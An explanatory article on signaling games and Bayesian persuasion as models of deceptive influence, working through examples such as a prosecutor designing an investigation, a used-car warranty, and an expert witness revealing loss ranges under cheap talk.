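# Bayesian persuasion and signaling games as models of deceptive influence

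## What is a signaling game?

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication in which one party, the sender, knows something that another party, the receiver, needs to know. The sender observes a fact and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the fact, then takes an action that matters to both of them. Economists use these games to study hiring, advertising, lobbying and trials. Biologists use them to study alarm calls, mating displays and the signals that offspring give their parents, and philosophers use them to study how signs come to have meaning.

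Signaling games are also the main formal tool for thinking about deception. The sender and receiver often want different things, so the sender may gain when the receiver gets the fact wrong. The receiver knows this and can discount what she hears. The details of the game determine how much the sender can still influence her and whether that influence counts as deception.

### States, messages and beliefs

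*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), written for a handbook of game theory, sets out the standard version. The sender knows the state, which is whatever fact matters for the receiver's decision. The receiver has only a prior, a probability for each possible state before she hears anything, and both parties know this prior. The sender picks a message, the receiver picks an action, and each then gets a payoff, a number that measures how well things turned out for that party. The sender's strategy gives the probability that he sends each message in each state. The receiver's strategy specifies what she does after each message.

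Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. Her prior probability of guilt is 0.3. She gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence (she also convicts when they are equally likely). If she learns nothing more, she always acquits.

Now give her a forensic report. Suppose that the laboratory reports a match for every guilty defendant and, by error, for one innocent defendant in seven. Bayes' rule turns her prior into a posterior, her probability after the message:

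P(guilty | match) = P(match | guilty) × P(guilty) ÷ [P(match | guilty) × P(guilty) + P(match | innocent) × P(innocent)]

= (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 1/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75

Counting defendants gives the same answer. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The laboratory reports a match for all 30 guilty defendants and 10 of the innocent ones, so 30 of the 40 matches belong to guilty people. After a report of no match, the probability of guilt is zero, because the laboratory reports a match for every guilty defendant.

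The judge's posterior is therefore 0.75 in forty cases out of a hundred and 0 in the other sixty, which averages to 0.3, the same as her prior. Andrew Little proves in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (2023) that the average posterior equals the prior whatever strategy the sender uses. If the judge expected the report to raise her probability of guilt on average, she ought to have raised it already. So no sender can make a rational receiver's beliefs more favorable on average. But a sender can still change the receiver's actions. The report increases the judge's convictions from zero to forty in a hundred, and a prosecutor who gets to choose the investigation can exploit that difference.

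### Equilibrium

The judge could apply Bayes' rule because she knew the laboratory's error rate. A sender with a stake in the outcome chooses his own error rate, and the receiver has to work it out from what he stands to gain. Game theorists model this situation using an equilibrium, which in Sobel's (2019) *Lying and Deception in Games* consists of a strategy for each party and a set of beliefs for the receiver. The sender cannot do better with another message given how the receiver responds, and the receiver cannot do better with another action given her beliefs. Her beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. In equilibrium she is therefore right about how often the sender lies, although she may well be wrong about the state.

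A used car, which is Kreps and Sobel's own example, shows what equilibria can look like. The round numbers here are only for illustration. The car is either sound and worth $10,000, or a lemon and worth nothing. The seller knows which. Buyers put the chance that it is sound at 0.3, and they compete, so the price rises to what they think the car is worth on average: $3,000 if they learn nothing. The seller has two messages, to offer a warranty or not to offer one. A warranty costs him more if the car is a lemon, because lemons break down. (Leave aside what the warranty itself is worth to the buyer.)

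If the warranty costs the seller $2,000 on a sound car and $12,000 on a lemon, there is a *separating* equilibrium, in which the sender sends different messages in different states. Owners of sound cars offer the warranty, sell for $10,000 and keep $8,000. Owners of lemons offer no warranty and receive nothing. A lemon owner who offered the warranty would spend $12,000 to collect $10,000, so he doesn't, and the buyer learns for certain whether the car is sound.

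The same game has a *pooling* equilibrium, in which the sender sends one message in every state. Nobody offers a warranty, and every car sells for $3,000. Sellers don't deviate because buyers would take any car offered with a warranty for a lemon. Bayes' rule cannot exclude this belief, because it is undefined for a message that has probability zero. Many theorists think that such beliefs are unreasonable, and Kreps and Sobel describe a well-known remedy, the *intuitive criterion*. The owner of a lemon would lose by offering this warranty, whatever buyers inferred from it. Buyers should therefore conclude that anyone who offers it has a sound car. Owners of sound cars will then offer it, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium.

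The remedy has a drawback. In a fuller model, where sellers can propose a warranty of any length together with a price, the same reasoning leaves only a separating equilibrium, even when 99 cars in 100 are sound. Every owner of a sound car then has to pay for a warranty because of a few lemons. Kreps and Sobel concede that pooling seems more reasonable in that case.

A shorter warranty might cost $1,000 on a sound car and $5,000 on a lemon. Separation then fails, because a lemon owner would spend $5,000 to collect $10,000. Pooling is still possible, but Little's formulas also give a *partly revealing* equilibrium, in which every owner of a sound car offers the warranty and so do three in seven owners of lemons. Out of 100 cars, 30 sound cars and 30 lemons then have a warranty, so buyers pay $5,000 for a car with a warranty and nothing for a car without. The false messages lower the price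 of a car with a warranty to exactly what the warranty costs a lemon owner, who therefore makes nothing either way and has no reason to change.

The same pattern appears in biological models. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies a game in which a child is needy or healthy and a parent decides whether to give it food or another resource. When signaling reduces the child's fitness only slightly, the game can have a "hybrid" equilibrium. Some children signal only when needy and others always signal, while some parents give only in response to the signal and others never give. No individual has to randomize, because the equilibrium can come from the right proportions of honest and dishonest members in the population.

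### Four limits on the sender

In the car example, only the cost of a false message keeps sellers even partly honest. Other models replace this cost with something else or leave it out.

| What limits the sender | Usual name | What keeps bad news from passing as good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: messages are free, unverifiable and not binding | Cheap talk | Only the sender's own interest in a good decision |
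| He may withhold information but cannot state a falsehood | Verifiable disclosure | The false message is unavailable, and silence looks bad |
| Messages cost more in some states than in others | Costly signaling | The price of imitation |
| He fixes a disclosure rule before he learns the state and cannot depart from it | Commitment, or Bayesian persuasion | The rule, which the receiver knows |

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced costly signaling to economics, with education as the message. A worker who produces 1 pays *y* for *y* units of schooling, while a worker who produces 2 pays only *y*/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else, the two groups separate for any *y\** between 1 and 2, even though schooling makes nobody more productive.

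A cheap-talk game always has a *babbling* equilibrium. The sender's messages are unrelated to the state, so the receiver ignores them, and because she ignores them, he has no reason to make them informative. The game may also have more informative equilibria, including ones in which the sender reveals only a range within which the state lies, but nothing in the game guarantees that the players will reach them.

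The assumptions overlap. Sobel, for instance, models verifiable disclosure as a game in which the penalty for a false statement is so large that lying is never worthwhile, which makes disclosure an extreme case of costly messages.

### Why a rational receiver listens

Little begins with a case in which the receiver should not be persuaded. Suppose that the sender wants the same thing in every state (a sale, a vote, a conviction) and can send any message without penalty. If one message worked better than the others, he would send it in every state. It would then carry no information about the state and could not persuade the receiver, so no equilibrium in this setting involves persuasion.

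People do persuade one another, so some step of the argument must fail in practice. Costly signaling is one of the five kinds of explanation Little identifies. A sender with bad news may want to send the good message but would lose more than they gain by sending it.

Another is common interest. Suppose the sender puts weight *b* on getting his favored action and weight 1 − *b* on the receiver's choosing correctly. When the news is bad, a successful lie gains him *b* and loses him 1 − *b*, so he can be honest in equilibrium as long as *b* is at most one half. The receiver can therefore believe a sender who has a considerable stake of his own, as long as he cares at least as much about the receiver's choosing correctly.

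Verifiable information works differently, because the sender has a reason to disclose it even without any goodwill toward the receiver. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to think it is as high as possible. He can prove the number or stay silent. If he reveals only numbers above 1/2, the receiver will estimate a silent sender's number at 1/4, the average of the concealed values, so a sender whose number is 0.4 would rather reveal it. If everyone above 1/4 reveals, the estimate falls to 1/8, and senders between 1/8 and 1/4 then have a reason to reveal too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until everything is revealed. It assumes that the receiver knows the sender has the information and draws the right conclusion from his silence, and both are strong assumptions outside a model.

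Reputation is a less dependable source of honesty. Consider an expert who wants to seem competent. If he is competent, he knows whether a policy will succeed and reports it truthfully. If he isn't, he doesn't know, but admitting this would reveal his incompetence, so he guesses, predicting success as often as policies of this kind succeed. The receiver learns something about the policy because some experts are competent, but the report doesn't help her tell whether this one is. If the expert would otherwise have been honest, his wish to seem competent makes communication worse.

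Commitment is the last of the five. A sender who settles in advance how often he will lie can keep the rate low enough for his good news to be believable. Little finds the assumption that senders can commit plausible for standing institutions, such as a media owner who gives general guidance on how to slant coverage, but a stretch for most conversation. He also doubts that these models have produced a simple, widely useful lesson, as the other four have.

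*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) combines cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in a single framework. It predicts that a sender's ability to commit makes communication more informative when messages are unverifiable and less informative when they are verifiable. Without commitment, a sender with one fixed goal conveys nothing if it can lie freely, so commitment can only add information. If lying is banned, the same sender reveals everything without commitment, so a sender who can commit will withhold some information.

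In all five explanations, the receiver's average belief stays where it began. This is a serious restriction, because studies find that partisan television shifts viewers' attitudes on average. Little suggests that this happens because viewers do not fully correct for the slant. Some real influence therefore probably depends on receivers being less than fully rational.

### Deception, with and without intention

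The traditional philosophical definition of deception does not rely on game theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The deceiver need not make a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. A deceiver can also create a false impression by saying something true. But the deceiver must succeed and must do so intentionally, which excludes accidents. If a speaker announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and a listener expects to hear about C. S. Lewis, the listener has a false belief, but many philosophers would deny that anybody deceived him.

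Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why this definition suits signaling games badly. Fireflies and butterflies have evolved to mislead predators or prey, but insects have no intentions about what other animals believe. Outright belief is also too blunt a standard. A large bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can raise enough doubt to make him fold. A signaling game contains probabilities and payoffs, so modelers wanted a definition in those terms.

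By the traditional definition, the lemon owner who offers the short warranty does not deceive his buyer, because she forms no false belief. The warranty raises her probability that the car is sound from 0.3 to 0.5, but she never believes outright that it is sound. She knows that half of the cars sold with this warranty are lemons, and she pays a price that is fair on average. Yet the car is worthless, so the warranty moves her away from the truth, and she loses $5,000.

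Many biologists, and later the philosopher Brian Skyrms, define deception by the sender's benefit instead of the intention that the traditional definition requires. If senders benefit from a misleading message, that explains why they keep sending it, so the receiver's error is no accident. This definition still doesn't settle whether the lemon owner deceives his buyer. He does better than a seller whose buyer knows the truth, but no better than if he had offered no warranty, because the warranty costs him exactly as much as it brings in.

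## How can a sender sway a rational receiver by choosing what evidence is produced?

The owner of a lemon knows what he is selling, so his buyer has to work out how often someone in his position would lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model removes that problem. The sender chooses what evidence will be produced before he learns the state, and the receiver sees both the choice and the result, which the sender cannot alter or hide. In their example, nobody lies to the judge, and she knows how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, yet the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would if the evidence always revealed the truth.

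### The prosecutor's investigation

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so his payoff is 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits. He doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, and he and the judge share a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report all the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat these decisions as the choice of a single disclosure rule, which gives the probability of each report if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent.

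A perfect investigation would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The laboratory in the earlier example, which wrongly reports a match for one innocent defendant in seven, raises this to 40. More errors of the same kind help the prosecutor further, up to a point. Suppose the investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share *e* of the innocent ones. Then

P(guilty | report of "guilty") = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*e*)

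The judge convicts if the probability of guilt after a "guilty" report is at least 0.5, which requires *e*, the probability that an innocent defendant gets that report, to be at most 3/7. The prosecutor therefore chooses 3/7. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. The judge's posterior for each of these 60 is 0.5, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

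| Share of innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Posterior after "guilty" | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | (stays at 0.3) | 0 | 70 |
| 0 (full disclosure) | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| 1/7 | 0.75 | 40 | 90 |
| 3/7 (the prosecutor's choice) | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 4/7 | 0.43 | 0 | 70 |

The last row is what keeps the prosecutor in check. If he pushes the error rate past 3/7, the judge stops acting on the report and he loses every conviction. (It matters little that she convicts when the odds are even. If she acquitted instead, he would set the rate just below 3/7 and get just under 60 percent.)

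The prosecutor's rule never clears a guilty defendant, because each guilty defendant reported as "guilty" lets him add an innocent one to the same group. It also never makes the judge more confident than she needs to be to convict, because he could instead add more innocent defendants to the group and still get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold generally. Under an optimal rule, the receiver is certain she is right whenever she takes the action the sender likes least. When the rule leaves her uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in some knife-edge cases.

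### What the judge gains

The judge's expected payoff is her chance of reaching the correct verdict. Without evidence, she acquits everyone and is right with probability 0.7. With full disclosure, she is always right. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30 defendants in 100 and correctly acquits 40, so her payoff is 0.7, the same as without evidence.

The investigation doesn't help the judge, even though it clears 40 innocent people beyond any doubt. Information helps a decision-maker only if it leads her to do something better than she would have done anyway. The judge would have acquitted those 40 in any case. A report of "guilty" changes her verdict, but the defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so a conviction is no more likely to be correct than an acquittal.

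The prosecutor's investigation does change the kind of mistake the judge makes. Out of 100 defendants, she frees 30 guilty ones without evidence and convicts 30 innocent ones with the investigation. Her payoffs count these mistakes as equally bad, which few real judges would accept. Suppose instead that she convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor can then have only one in 21 innocent defendants reported as "guilty", and he gets 33 convictions in 100. (For any threshold above 0.3, his conviction rate is 0.3 divided by the threshold.) A stricter judge therefore gets a more accurate investigation, but she still gains nothing by her own standard, because the prosecutor again stops at the point where she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can make the sender's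 rule less informative, because he needs less evidence to persuade a receiver who already leans toward the action he wants.

A rational receiver who decides alone cannot lose on average from evidence of this kind, because she could ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, limited rationality may be a cause. Whether a scheme the receiver understands and accepts can still be manipulative is a separate question.

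The guarantee does not extend to groups. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters who decide by majority whether to adopt a proposal. In each of three equally likely states, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1. Each voter would lose 0.3 on average, so without further information they all vote no. If they knew the state, the two losers would still vote no. But a politician can commission a policy experiment that only rules out one of the three states.

 

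If the experiment rules out the only state in which one voter would gain, that voter is sure to lose. One of the other two will gain 1.1 and the other will lose 1, with even odds for each. Both therefore expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes. The proposal passes every time, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

### Which beliefs can a sender produce?

The prosecutor's best rule is easy to find because there are only two states and two verdicts. In most problems, a sender could choose among infinitely many tests, with any number of possible results. Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify this choice by looking only at the posteriors the tests lead to.

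A rational receiver's posteriors always average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*. The prosecutor's rule gives a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

The converse is also true: for every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some disclosure rule produces it. The recipe is

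P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) ÷ P(state)

Suppose the prosecutor wants a report of "guilty" to arrive with probability 0.6 and leave the judge believing with probability 0.5 that the defendant is guilty. The recipe makes the probability of that report 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones, which matches his rule. This is Bayes' rule applied in reverse. Whenever the posteriors average to the prior, the message probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the recipe gives a valid rule. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives the same result under its older name, the *splitting lemma*, which describes the sender as splitting the prior into several posteriors.

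A rational receiver's posterior beliefs must average to her prior, and this is the only restriction on them. Within that limit, the sender can choose which posteriors he wants her to have and how often, then design an investigation that produces them.

### Reading the answer off a graph

We can find the best distribution by graphing the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis and the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis. Below 0.5 the judge acquits, so the payoff is 0. At 0.5 the payoff jumps to 1 and stays there. If the prosecutor provides no evidence, the probability stays at the prior of 0.3 and his payoff is 0.

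A rule with two messages produces two posteriors, each corresponding to a point on this step function. Because the posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining the two points. Full disclosure produces posteriors of 0 and 1, which gives an expected payoff of 0.3. The laboratory with the one-in-seven error rate produces posteriors of 0 and 0.75, which gives 0.4. The steepest line from the point at 0 goes to the edge of the step at 0.5, which gives 0.6.

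That line, continued flat at height 1 from 0.5 onward, is the *concave closure* of the step. It is the lowest curve that never dips below the original graph and never bends upward, like a string pulled tight over the top. If *p* is the prior, V(*p*) = 2*p* up to 0.5 and V(*p*) = 1 beyond it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that in every problem of this kind the sender's best payoff is the height of the concave closure at the prior, and that he gains from persuasion only where the closure lies above the original graph. The prosecutor therefore gains at any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5.

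Nobody can draw the graph when there are more than three states, so Kamenica and Gentzkow rely on general properties of the solution instead.

### Recommendations that the receiver will follow

The prosecutor cares only about the verdict, so he loses nothing by using a rule with one message for each verdict. An investigation might end in a confession, a fingerprint match or a witness who wavers, but he can relabel every result that would lead the judge to convict as "convict" and the rest as "acquit." If convicting is best for her after a confession and also after a fingerprint match, it is still best when she knows only that one of the two occurred. She therefore follows the recommendation, and each verdict is as likely in each state as before. Kamenica and Gentzkow add in a web appendix that the sender never needs more messages than there are actions or states, whichever is smaller.

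This step relies on the receiver maximizing her expected payoff. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) identifies the underlying condition, which is that an action that is best at two beliefs must also be best at every belief between them. A judge might dislike being unsure so much that she hears a case only when she is nearly certain, one way or the other, and otherwise passes it to a colleague. She would hear the case at a probability of 0.05 and at 0.95. If the sender merged the two messages into "hear this case", her probability would fall between those values and she would pass the case on.

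Where the condition holds, the sender's problem can be solved with a short calculation instead of a graph. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, call a rule *obedient* if the receiver always wants to do what it recommends. Let *g* and *e* be the probabilities that the prosecutor's rule recommends conviction for a guilty and an innocent defendant. The judge obeys the recommendation to convict if 0.3*g* is at least 0.7*e*. The prosecutor wants to maximize the probability of conviction, 0.3*g* + 0.7*e*, so he sets *g* to 1 and *e* to 3/7.

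Bergemann and Morris use the same method to study a receiver with information of her own. In their example, a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves her money in gains 0.9 (one of the values they use) if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent, while withdrawing gives her 0. With no information, she withdraws. A regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals recommends withdrawing in only 10 percent of insolvent cases. In 100 cases, the regulator then recommends staying for 50 solvent banks and 45 insolvent ones, so her total gain of 45 offsets her total loss of 45.

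The depositor may also have a private indication of the bank's health. If it is right 70 percent of the time, then by Bergemann and Morris's formula she will withdraw in at least 43 percent of insolvent cases, even if the regulator knows what she has seen and tailors the recommendation to it. In general, the better informed the receiver is, the fewer outcomes the sender can bring about. Further information would especially help the judge. The report of "guilty" leaves her at even odds, so Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a small amount would raise her payoff.

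### When persuasion pays

The prosecutor gains from his investigation because unfavorable evidence leaves him no worse off. The evidence must sometimes raise the judge's belief in guilt and sometimes lower it. Raising it can turn an acquittal into a conviction, while lowering it only confirms an acquittal she would have given anyway. If her prior probability of guilt were 0.6, she would convict by default, and he would do best not to investigate.

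Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize this into two conditions. First, there must be some information that the sender would want to share if he had it. Second, small changes in the receiver's beliefs around her prior must leave her action unchanged. The sender can benefit from persuasion only if the first condition holds, and he always can if both hold. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the second condition holds for almost every prior.

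The shape of the sender's payoff graph also determines how much he discloses. If it bends upward everywhere (is convex), he prefers the receiver's beliefs to be spread out, so he reveals everything. If it bends downward everywhere (is concave), he reveals nothing. The prosecutor's graph is a step, which is neither convex nor concave, so he reveals only part of the information.

Their example of a lobbyist has both of the extreme cases. A politician wants the policy that is best for society, a number between 0 and 1, and sets policy equal to her expectation of it. The lobbyist commissions a study, and its results are public. His group's preferred policy is a weighted average, with weight α on the socially best policy and weight 1 − α on a fixed target above 1. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and its own favorite. After some algebra, the only part of the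 lobbyist's payoff that his study can affect is

(2α − 1) × (the politician's expectation)²

This is convex if α is above 1/2 and concave if it is below, so he commissions a fully revealing study in the first case and none in the second. For instance, suppose the best policy is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 and the target is 2. With α = 0.8, the lobbyist's average loss is 0.094 under full disclosure and 0.148 under none. With α = 0.2, the losses are 1.498 and 1.444, so he prefers no study. The target doesn't affect his choice, however extreme it is, because the choice depends only on how much he wants policy to respond to the facts.

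Actual industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry more than independent studies do, which doesn't fit this result. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the findings afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in the example.

A seller who offers a free trial is closer to the prosecutor. The consumer buys if she expects the product to suit her at least as well as her alternative, and without a trial she doesn't expect that. The seller's best trial leaves some consumers sure that the product is not for them and the others just hopeful enough to buy. A car salesman might tell certain customers to buy something else, since this makes him more credible to the rest. Like the judge, the consumers gain nothing on average.

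### An upper limit for every other kind of communication

No other form of communication would get this judge to convict more than 60 percent of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in their web appendix that the committed sender's best payoff is at least as high as the sender's payoff in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The proof covers cheap talk, costly signaling, verifiable disclosure and games in which lying lowers the sender's payoff.

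A sender who can commit does at least as well as in any equilibrium of these games, because he can reproduce its outcome. In each state, the equilibrium leads the receiver to take each action with some probability, and the sender can commit to a rule that recommends each action with the same probabilities. The receiver obeys because she was willing to take those actions before, and the recommendation tells her nothing that would change her mind. The sender may also find a rule that does better. Without commitment, the prosecutor would get no convictions by his word alone.

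Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, gives an example where the gap is smaller. There are two states and four possible actions for the receiver, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the sender in either state. With no communication, she takes the one worth 0. If the sender knows the state and talks freely, he can get at most 2 on average. If he reports to a neutral mediator who then recommends an action to the receiver, he can get 2.5. If he can commit, he gets 2.8.

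In the first two cases, the receiver's responses must leave the sender no reason to misreport the state. A sender who can commit doesn't face that constraint. In the example, the receiver's payoff is 3.6 without information, 4.1 with the mediator and 3.8 under commitment. So evidence from a committed sender can benefit the receiver, though the prosecutor's did not, but here she would do better if the sender couldn't commit and used the mediator.

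The limit applies to receivers who share the sender's prior and update by Bayes' rule. A judge who took every accusation at face value would convict everyone.

### The debt to Aumann and Maschler

The mathematics is about four decades older than Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it, partly with Richard Stearns, in reports for the United States disarmament agency between 1966 and 1968, and published the reports as a book in 1995. Forges recounts that they were concerned with a practical problem of the Cold War. A side that acts on secret information also reveals it, which could be disastrous in the long run.

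Aumann and Maschler modeled two opponents who play a game over and over, where only one of them knows which of several possible games it is. Renault gives an example with two equally likely games. If the informed player uses his knowledge fully, his opponent soon learns which game they are playing and holds him to an average payoff of 0. If he ignores his knowledge, he also gets 0. But he can guarantee himself 1 by choosing his moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the true game, so that the probability his opponent assigns to the first game moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. Aumann and Maschler showed that the most he can guarantee in the long run is the concave closure of what he would get by revealing nothing.

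Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge their debt to Aumann and Maschler and call the two problems mathematically analogous. Early moves in an infinitely repeated game don't affect the long-run average payoff, so they can serve purely as messages. They add that Aumann and Maschler's equilibrium concept "implicitly" allows for commitment. Forges disputes this because Aumann and Maschler's informed player already knows the state when he moves, so he must be willing to carry out his own random choice, whereas the prosecutor chooses his investigation without knowing the state and cannot depart from it. Forges adds that the harder part of the original work was proving that the informed player could not guarantee himself more. That proof requires a strategy for his opponent that prevents him from doing so, a role Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver does not have.

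### Is commitment realistic?

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that commitment is a strong assumption but argue that it is weaker than it looks. The sender need not be able to learn the whole truth, because the state can represent the most he could learn. He also has no reason to investigate further after the first results, because under the best rule no further evidence would raise his expected payoff.

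Suppose instead that the prosecutor sees the result privately and may withhold some or all of it, but cannot lie, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the possible outcomes are the same as when he must report everything. This is consistent with Fréchette and colleagues' prediction that a sender who cannot lie reveals everything unless he can commit, because their sender knows the state, while the prosecutor chooses how much to learn. He ends up revealing everything he learns, so he protects himself by limiting what he learns.

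Kamenica and Gentzkow list five kinds of setting in which they think the assumption is a reasonable approximation:

- The law may impose it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. He would volunteer unfavorable evidence anyway, so all of it should reach the judge.
- Some institutions know the facts but fix in advance how coarsely they will report them. A school may adopt a grading policy with few grades, and a rating agency may choose a procedure for scoring hospitals.
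- Organizations often bind themselves by contract or reputation to gather certain information, as firms do for performance reviews and academic departments do for tenure decisions.
- Sometimes the public can see that a study is under way and can check its results later. Major biomedical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and drug companies must submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance.
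- The receiver may watch the evidence being produced, as when a soft drink maker runs a public taste test or a software company offers a limited trial version.

The trial registry is the most convincing case, because it makes both the design and the result public. The *Brady* rule is less complete, because it obliges a prosecutor to hand over what he finds, but the judge in the model must also know that his investigation wrongly implicates three of every seven innocent people. A duty to disclose evidence doesn't by itself give her that number. Kamenica and Gentzkow raise a different difficulty with *Brady*. If an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor no longer controls what evidence exists, and he must report the new evidence even when it hurts his case.

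## What can be communicated when nothing binds the sender?

Suppose the prosecutor cannot commit to an investigation. He privately learns whether the defendant is guilty and then tells the judge whatever he likes, and nobody can check it. He might promise to follow his old rule, but that rule requires him to clear four in seven innocent defendants, and he would rather accuse them all. The judge expects him to break his promise and accuse everyone, so an accusation leaves her belief that the defendant is guilty at 0.3, and she acquits.

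More elaborate messages don't help the prosecutor. He sends only the messages that give him the best chance of a conviction. If that chance were above zero, the judge would have to put the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more after each of them. Her posteriors would then average at least 0.5, but they have to average to her prior of 0.3. So without commitment his conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero. The judge is no worse off, since the prosecutor's investigation never improved her chance of a correct verdict.

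The prosecutor fails completely because he wants the same verdict whatever the truth. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) deals with a sender whose interests partly follow the receiver's. When the state is higher, both of them want a higher action, but the sender's favorite is always somewhat higher than the receiver's. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the sender reveals, in effect, only a range in which the state lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem itself holds.)

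### A witness who wants a little more

Suppose the judge now has to award damages. The plaintiff's loss could be anything from zero to $1 million, with every amount equally likely, and his expert witness knows the true figure. The judge wants the award to equal the loss, but the witness wants it to be $40,000 higher. If the loss is ω and the award is *a*, both in millions of dollars, the judge's payoff is −(*a* − ω)² and the witness's is −(*a* − ω − *b*)², where *b* is the witness's bias, here 0.04.

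The judge can't rely on exact figures. If she took them at face value, the witness would add $40,000 to each one. If she subtracted $40,000, he would add $80,000, and so on. Broad categories work better because they force him to exaggerate by a lot or not at all. Suppose he knows the loss is $300,000 and wants an award of $340,000. If reporting the true category leads to an award of $345,000 and reporting the next one up leads to $755,000, he does best to tell the truth.

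The categories have to be the right size. A judge who knows only that the loss lies in some interval awards its midpoint. Now take a loss exactly on the boundary between two intervals. The witness must be indifferent between claiming the lower interval and claiming the upper one. Otherwise, witnesses with losses just to one side of the boundary would also want to switch. His ideal award is the boundary plus *b*, so this has to be halfway between the two awards on offer:

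boundary + *b* = (lower award + upper award) ÷ 2

The upper award is therefore 2*b* farther from the boundary than the lower award. Each award is half its interval's length from the boundary, so the upper interval is 4*b* longer than the lower one.

This rule limits how many intervals there can be. If the first has length ℓ, then *N* intervals have a total length of *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. The largest *N* that satisfies this is

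N(*b*) = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number

With a bias of 0.04, the formula gives 3.07, which rounds up to four. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96) ÷ 4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49.

| What the judge learns about the loss | Her award |
|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 to $180,000 | $95,000 |
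| $180,000 to $510,000 | $345,000 |
| $510,000 to $1 million | $755,000 |

At the $180,000 boundary, for example, the witness would like an award of $220,000, and the awards of $95,000 and $345,000 are each $125,000 away from that. Claims of a small loss are more precise than claims of a large one because the witness is tempted only to overstate the loss.

### The price of vagueness

Even a modest bias greatly reduces how much the witness can communicate. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the losses for several biases as a benchmark for language models. The table converts these losses into the judge's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) and adds the case where cheap talk conveys nothing. The last column gives her error if she lets the witness set the award himself.

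| Bias | Most intervals possible | Typical error after hearing the witness | Typical error if the witness decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | 4 | $115,000 | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | 3 | $162,000 | $80,000 |
| $120,000 | 2 | $188,000 | $120,000 |
| $250,000 | 1 (babbling) | $289,000 | $250,000 |

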